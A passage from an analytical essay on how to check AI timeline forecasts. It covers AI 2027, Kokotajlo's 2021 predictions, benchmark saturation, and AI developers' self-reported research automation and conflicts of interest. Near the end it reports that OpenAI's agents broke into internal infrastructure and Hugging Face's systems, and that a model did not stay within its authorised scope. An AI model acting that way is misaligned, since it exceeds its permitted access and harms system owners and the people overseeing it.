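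So far the more careful model has not clearly outperformed its authors' opinions. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition pointed to an earlier date than the new model did. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, but every revision since has moved it earlier again. The old model, which gave dates of 2027 and 2028, also looks better now than its replacement. These comparisons could still reverse, since no Automated Coder exists yet. The model's main advantage over intuition is that outsiders can see which assumption failed.

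### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon after AI automates research depends on progress compounding, as better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* discusses this possibility. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

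Even if AI did all AI research, progress could still slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next two take 15 and 18.75 months, and progress keeps slowing. The disagreement is largely about whether that multiplier is below or above two, and nobody has measured it well.

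A commenter on Interconnects, a blog about AI, argues that an intelligence explosion would be rapid. The commenter thinks AI could well automate research engineering within a few years. People working without AI might then need another five years to build systems that can do all of AI research, but if the automated engineers made research five times as fast, it would take one year. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, thought superhuman coders could arrive soon but disagreed that superintelligence would follow as quickly as it does in that scenario.

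The usual objection is that some part of the work won't speed up. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter points out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can substitute for that work, then even instant coding can at most double their output. In general, if AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole gets done 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating 90% of the work therefore makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

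Sceptics can use this formula to argue that the last few per cent will hold everything back. Pistillo and colleagues conclude instead that each step towards full automation brings a larger gain than the one before, so companies will face growing pressure to remove people from the process. Computing power is a harder limit, because AI can't instantly produce more chips to run experiments on. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today.

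METR's report gives each side some support. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It also saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, according to Infobae, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the bottleneck conclusion.

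Progress can also seem to accelerate when nothing has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined growth rate would rise towards tenfold even if neither company's growth rate changed. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

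A doubled pace of progress is not yet evidence of compounding, because AI assistants could have given researchers a single large boost, after which progress would continue at a steady doubled rate. If each speedup does lead to further speedups, the same measurement at Anthropic in late 2027 should find a pace well above twice the old one.

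## How is a forecast checked against research progress before its date arrives?

A forecast of AGI in 2030 can't be scored until 2030, but it usually implies developments in 2026 and 2027 that people can check. Somebody has to work out those implications in advance, because afterwards a motivated reader can make almost any year of AI news fit the forecast.

### Turning a distant date into a test for next year

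The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, can be checked against progress in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a central run of the group's original model at the scenario's pace reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's longest 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would have to double about every 45 days to reach 120 hours by the end of the year.

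The scenario can then be compared with a plain trend line for the same date. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it will reach about 20 hours by the end of 2026. A result near 20 hours would fit ordinary progress and count against the scenario's schedule, while a result near 120 hours would exceed the trend and support the schedule. METR can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, so it may not be able to tell these results apart.

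The size of the revision should depend on how differently the rival views predicted the result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the forecast is right / chance if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader gives the scenario a 25% chance of being right. A result that is 90% likely if the scenario is right and 80% likely if it is wrong raises that chance only to 27%. A result that is 60% likely if the scenario is right and 10% likely if it is wrong raises it to 67%. If that second result fails to appear, the chance should fall from 25% to 13%.

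Forecasters also need to set the resolution criteria before they see the result. The annual State of AI Report (2026) writes each prediction as a named event with a threshold and a deadline, and never edits the wording. Even so, its ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five "partials" and three misses, so its success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials.

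When grading a forecast early, it helps to say in advance what evidence would change the verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as still open or too early to grade. For each verdict, it lists the evidence that would reverse it.

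*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) offers another useful design, with two tasks in each of five areas. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. If those probabilities are accurate, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. Nine successes would suggest that progress is faster than forecast, and only one would suggest that it is slower.

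Some forecasts don't include intermediate predictions, but an outsider can supply them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to be proven wrong, then describes what would have to happen in the meantime for it to come true. The author gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true and wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions itself.

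People can also check a model's inputs long before they can check its output. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. According to the retrospective, her estimates of company spending and the falling price of computing were close, but she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was actually 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Anyone tracking algorithmic progress could have seen well before 2050 that her date was probably too late.

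### The 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of AI progress in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected developers to have language models write notes to themselves before answering, and then to organise several models into "bureaucracies" that review one another's work. Developers now call these techniques chain of thought and agent frameworks. He predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026.

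Astral Codex Ten, whose author had helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, wrote that "He got it all right", then conceded some exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen.

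A more systematic grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), is less flattering, although the grader was impressed.

| Year described | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader's totals row gives 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which is an adding mistake. Overall, 54% of the predictions were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, so the grading is less independent than it looks.

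Counting correct predictions rewards obvious ones, so the grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend behind it). Every prediction the grader marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. One of the most impressive successes was an estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A commenter pointed to Grok-2, which used about 3 × 10²⁵.

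The essay averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness (1.34 when calculated from the table), while Isaac Asimov's predictions scored 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study. But Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. A comparison with other forecasts written in 2021 would be a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, but the grader didn't have one.

Two people reached opposite verdicts on one of Kokotajlo's predictions because its wording was vague. He wrote that nobody would release substantially bigger models in 2024, and the grader listed this among his best predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), the interviewer said that some bigger models had been trained that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both verdicts are defensible, because he never said how much bigger counted as "substantially" bigger.

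The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society. Kokotajlo expected partisan AI to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives in the West used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he couldn't rule out that AI influences opinion in ways nobody has detected. He also overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and underestimated how many people would use chatbots. This mixed record matters for *AI 2027* because its later chapters depend on robot factories and on American and Chinese government decisions as well as on software.

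### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Dividing the time the scenario took to reach a given level by the time the world took gives the pace for a single measure. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI actually reached that value by October. The increase took roughly two months in the scenario and six in reality, so it happened at about a third of the predicted pace.

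For a benchmark score, it can be easier to compare the actual gain with the predicted one. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The headline figure depends on how the grader averages such different results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group thinks computing power is a poor guide to what AI can do, so it averaged within each category first, which gives 58–66%.

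The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. The takeoff in *AI 2027* runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by a pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff would begin around May 2027 at a pace of 84% and around April 2028 at 58%, so the choice of average alone moves the start by almost a year.

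The calculation also assumes that the world stays behind the scenario by the same fraction. That is doubtful because, in the scenario, progress speeds up once AI does the research. By November 2026, the same forecasters judged that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions make many small choices that outsiders might make differently. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The corrected curve is more useful for judging the model's assumptions, but the published forecast should be judged by the original curve, since that is what readers saw.

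The list of predictions can change too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to calculate dates. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and some older predictions about computing power. Removing expired predictions is reasonable for measuring current speed, but some of the apparent acceleration may come from the shorter list.

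The group's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. A survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the authors, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, but people are more likely to question a measure when it suggests they were wrong, and an outside grader would probably have recorded a miss. Still, there is little sign that the authors were trying to make themselves look good. They record other misses, such as the scenario's claim that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, and in February they led with the less flattering average.

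Outsiders have also checked the scenario. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) did so in July 2025, only 13% of the way through the period before the scenario's AI becomes fully self-improving. Fast and slow forecasts still predict nearly the same world at that point, so a good or bad grade would not have meant much.

### How benchmarks stop measuring progress

A benchmark saturates when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure further improvement. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, saturated within fourteen months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

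These scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the top tier from 50 problems to 43. Almost all of the rise was real, though. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were so faulty that no correct answer could earn a point, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems. But forecasters are still left with a test that can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a much better mathematician.

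A benchmark score can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, and a "harness" is the program that passes them to the model and manages what it remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports same-day scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. A forecast that a model would score 90% by the end of 2026 would be right or wrong depending on the harness, so the forecaster has to choose one beforehand. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the other may be closer to what a well-equipped user can achieve.

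Flaws in a benchmark can distort the grading of a forecast in either direction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. These opposing effects make the scenario's clearest benchmark miss hard to interpret. OpenAI has also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

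Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such errors matter most when scores are high. If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model whose score rises from 94% to 98% may only have learned the wrong answers.

### What a passed milestone supports

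Reaching a milestone supports a whole forecast when the later parts depend on the same cause and people who reject the forecast expected something else. Most of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 don't meet the second condition, because someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff could also have predicted useful but unreliable agents and fast-growing revenue. The authors acknowledge that a few of the descriptions they graded as accurate were already true when they published.

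The scenario's later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research, so measurements of that effect are the best test of them. The AI Futures Project had predicted that AI would make progress on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February this prediction was among its weaker results, mainly because its starting estimate was too high. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it hadn't known about that study when it made its estimate.

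A pace percentage is misleading when the forecaster misjudged the starting point. Suppose a forecaster estimated AI's effect at 1.3 and predicted it would reach 1.5 a year later, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The effect grew by 0.2, as predicted, but measured from the published starting value of 1.3, there has been no progress.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic is more relevant to the takeoff than the benchmark results are. It supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up research, but not yet the claim that the speedups compound. It has little bearing on the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone. A second commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that the authors grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously, while their claims about whether AI shares human goals cannot be tested until something goes seriously wrong.

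The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay only partly supports *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Collier that it should move her opinion by an amount that is "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He correctly predicted the progression from text-prediction models to chatbots, chain of thought and agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more steps, including new architectures and an intelligence explosion, and nobody has a record of predicting those.

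A scenario's details should also count for less than its main claims, whether they come true or not. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary happening. The most likely story for any single month leaves such an event out, but the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some individually unlikely events. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the scenario assigns to its AI.

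The same result can mean different things to different forecasters. Epoch AI analysed the survey on 2025 benchmarks and found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher FrontierMath scores. A surprising score should change their forecast for HLMI. Others expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of progress towards it, so they can accept a score of 97.6% without changing their forecast. They should then tell readers what other measure would change it. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project what would shorten its timelines, its list included a clearly accelerating trend in METR's measurements and revenue from AI coding that seemed likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers.

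### Holding sceptics to the same test

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he shares with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year as jessicata, graded this correct. She thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. A commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do the task that requires more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, which would bring the total to only two.

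Marcus deserves credit for a prediction that could have failed, but its success hardly counts against fast timelines. *AI 2027* also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable, which is presumably consistent with his prediction. If *AI 2027* had given his prediction a 90% chance and he had given it 98%, the prediction's success would favour his view by a factor of only 1.09. Checking the same list at the end of 2027 will distinguish the two views much better.

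Taylor's own sceptical prediction failed. In 2023 she considered a puzzle that asks for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times in a row. She wouldn't have been surprised if AI solved that exact puzzle by 2025, but she thought it would probably fail a similar puzzle that people find easy. She later graded this false and said she had underestimated language models, especially reasoning models. She hadn't specified which similar puzzles would count, so she could have defended the prediction by searching until she found one that AI failed. She could have prevented this by writing down five puzzles in 2023.

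*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which calls *AI 2027* "way off", has the same weakness. It predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, but it is unclear whether AI that makes research 1.3 times as fast would count. Setting a threshold of 1.5 or 2 times, and naming an organisation to estimate the speedup, would let both sides agree in advance on how to decide who was right.

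Counting the errors of each camp is misleading. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, eight overestimated progress. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. When researchers have asked a whole panel the same questions, the forecasters have more often underestimated progress, as they did on MATH and MMLU.

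A bet avoids this problem because both sides have to answer the same question. Taylor's list includes a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have produced any interesting mathematical research by 31 December 2030, with a named third person as judge. If the stakes are equal, the bet shows only which side of 50% each person is on, so both people would also have to publish their probabilities before anyone could score their forecasts.

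## Should AI developers' predictions be believed, given what they stand to gain?

The people who run AI companies can test models that nobody outside has seen, which ought to make them good forecasters. They also profit when investors, customers and recruits expect those models to be powerful. The deadlines for some of their predictions have passed, so outsiders can check how accurate those predictions were.

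### What company leaders said, and what happened

In March 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how AI would affect jobs. He answered that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He did not say whose code he meant, but Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code.

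The six months ended in September 2025. About a month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share of Anthropic's code written by AI, using public statements and private conversations with staff. In January, Fortune (2026) gave a range for most other businesses, and in June Anthropic published its own count in *When AI builds itself*. "Merged" code is code that programmers have added to a shared codebase.

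| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | October 2025 | probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code at most other businesses | January 2026 | 20–40% | Fortune |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic |

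If Amodei meant code in general, which is the natural reading of an answer about jobs, he was wrong by a wide margin. Microsoft put the AI-written share of its code at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* attributed about 29% of Python functions in American code on GitHub to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Google has since put its share at 75%. If Amodei meant merged code at Anthropic, he was wrong mainly about the date. He was roughly right and on time only if one-off scripts count.

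Anthropic's figure of 80% may be too low, because other software, rather than people, wrote some of the remaining lines. If that software wrote a tenth of all the lines, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would have written at least 89% of the rest. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's merged code, so anyone who dismissed Amodei's prediction as absurd missed a very large change.

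Redwood Research interprets Amodei's prediction as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Another forecaster who had put the chance of failure at 75% would have given the actual outcome about twice the probability he did, which is only mild evidence against him as a forecaster. His later statements are more worrying. About seven months after the prediction, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly, though journalists reported his first answer.

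The twelve-month part of the prediction can hardly be wrong, because a claim that something "may" happen is compatible with any outcome. Amodei was equally cautious in January 2026, when he said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most software work. But at the 2025 event he also made a prediction that others can score. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI had improved about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a large error for someone who makes predictions two to four years ahead.

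OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" by September 2026 is harder to grade. As evidence, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that this evidence is mostly about spending. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

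OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more useful. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it is unclear what result would have led OpenAI to announce a failure.

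Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, makes firmer predictions. In 2024, as jessicata quotes him, he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At the end of 2025, AI beat most people at many tasks but still failed at others that people find easy, so he was wrong on the ordinary meaning of his words. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". If "for sure" means 100% and superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026, his logarithmic score would be minus infinity.

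Companies' predictions have sometimes been too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. If the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 holds up, AI made a significant discovery more than a year earlier than OpenAI expected.

### What insiders know, and what slants their statements

Company staff know how well unreleased models perform, what internal tests have found and how their own researchers use AI. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, says outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that when METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company gave it interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

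This knowledge should help most with predictions about the next few months, and much less with predictions about 2035 or extinction, because nobody has yet built the systems they concern. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that even with current models, a company doesn't truly know what they can do until a million people are using them. His prediction about code should have been easy for an insider to get right, since it looked only six months ahead and, on the more generous reading, concerned his own company.

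Money is the most obvious reason to slant a prediction. Investors pay more for a company if they expect its products to transform the economy. Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares to the public days before publishing its June account of AI speeding up AI research, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

Companies also compete for researchers, many of whom want to work where the important discoveries will happen and where the work is done safely. Redwood Research alleges that Anthropic's leaders have not corrected some convenient misconceptions among their employees, such as the belief that the company would not push AI's abilities forward. Regulation gives companies another motive. According to TechCentral.ie, industry critics and White House officials say that Anthropic overstates worst cases to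 slow its rivals.

Developers who believe in their mission can make distorted forecasts without being dishonest. By Amodei's account, he and his cofounders were among the first to see that models would keep improving with more data and computing power, when many people doubted it. They were right, and the experience may have taught them to dismiss objections too readily. He uses the same trends to predict that AI will match Nobel Prize winners. He may well be right, but having been right once against the majority is little evidence that his forecasts are reliable.

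These pressures can also lead companies to understate what AI can do. In a risk report, a company has to persuade readers that its models are safe enough, so it has a reason to play down how much AI can speed up research. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. Anthropic had summarised some of its evidence instead of presenting it, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A company might overstate automation to investors and understate it to safety reviewers, so it helps to ask what the company wants from a document's readers.

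### When companies measure their own automation

Redwood Research puts little trust in Amodei's unprepared remarks but believes precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, because these have more safeguards against falsehood. Anthropic tries to provide that kind of precision in its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

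Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A person still supervises all of that 26%, so the word "leads" can suggest more than Anthropic claims. If Claude did this share instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

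Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In July 2026 its researchers sampled 20% of activities each week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Anthropic was thus using Claude to help measure Claude's contribution. The researchers did check for one likely error, which is that a list of old tasks would exaggerate automation if people had moved on to new kinds of work that AI can't do. A comparison with tasks from January showed no sign of this.

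Another Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two sets were mixed equally, the models would win about 42% of the time. Nobody knows what mixture ordinary research contains, so the 64% isn't evidence that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

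The amount of code written is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. One reader, who would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold, argued that good engineers reject poor code before merging it.

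Anthropic publishes these caveats, so its figures deserve more trust than an estimate an executive gives on stage. They deserve even more trust where METR, which had access to internal data, independently found that development had sped up. McCandlish defends Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity is also a conflict of interest.

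### Are extinction warnings marketing?

Bloomberg reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good. Their reasoning is that customers will pay for a model powerful enough to end humanity. The companies' timing gives this charge some support. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI published its evidence that AI was speeding up its research on the same September weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

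One way to test whether developers believe their own warnings is to look for sacrifices they would make only if they did. Signing a letter requires little sacrifice. Musk signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months, and a few months later he publicly launched his own AI company, as Gizmodo recalls. Anthropic's June 2026 offer also required little sacrifice. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the systems needed to verify this don't exist.

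The history of the warnings is harder to explain as marketing. Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, years before Anthropic had anything to sell (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before the launch of ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. If so, the company gave up a chance to be first in a huge market, although nobody could have known then how much that chance was worth.

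Marketing is an even worse explanation for warnings from people who leave AI companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He may have given up a great deal of money by quitting a company worth almost a trillion dollars shortly before its stock-market debut, and his accusation did nothing to help Anthropic sell Claude. Christiano publicly supported the warning, saying he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

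Employees who speak out but keep their jobs give up less than those who resign. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom discussed human extinction, according to the Czech news site SMARTmania. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. About 1,337 employees of AI companies have also signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic.

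Companies have also paused some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In August, it further restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that the model might have critical cyber abilities.

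OpenAI's own data suggest that the August restrictions were a smaller sacrifice than they might seem. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished product probably costs more than moving computing power from one model to another. Still, any software company has good reasons to stop agents that break into other people's systems, and to withhold a product that might do so when customers use it. These decisions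 are good evidence that the companies fear security failures, but weaker evidence that they fear extinction.

Amodei's call for a slowdown, published on 12 September, put him at odds with President Donald Trump, who dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, just as Anthropic was preparing to go public. But a slowdown that applies to everyone also protects whoever is ahead. Amodei said his plan would not require giving up commercial advantage or America's lead in AI, according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Their support makes it less likely that the plan was a trick to hold them back, although all of them would benefit if newcomers had to slow down.

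Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the call asked too little. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much a coordination problem constrains them, since any of them could stop on its own. Anthropic replies in its June account that a unilateral pause would do little except change which company was in front. That may be true, but it also lets Anthropic carry on. While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

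So the charge that these warnings are marketing has some force against company statements, especially those that call for no sacrifice, but very little against Coxon. In any case, it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from a true warning.

### Why sincere people can still be wrong

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence about what he believes, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do, because sincere predictions can be wrong. Herbert Simon, for example, sincerely believed that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967.

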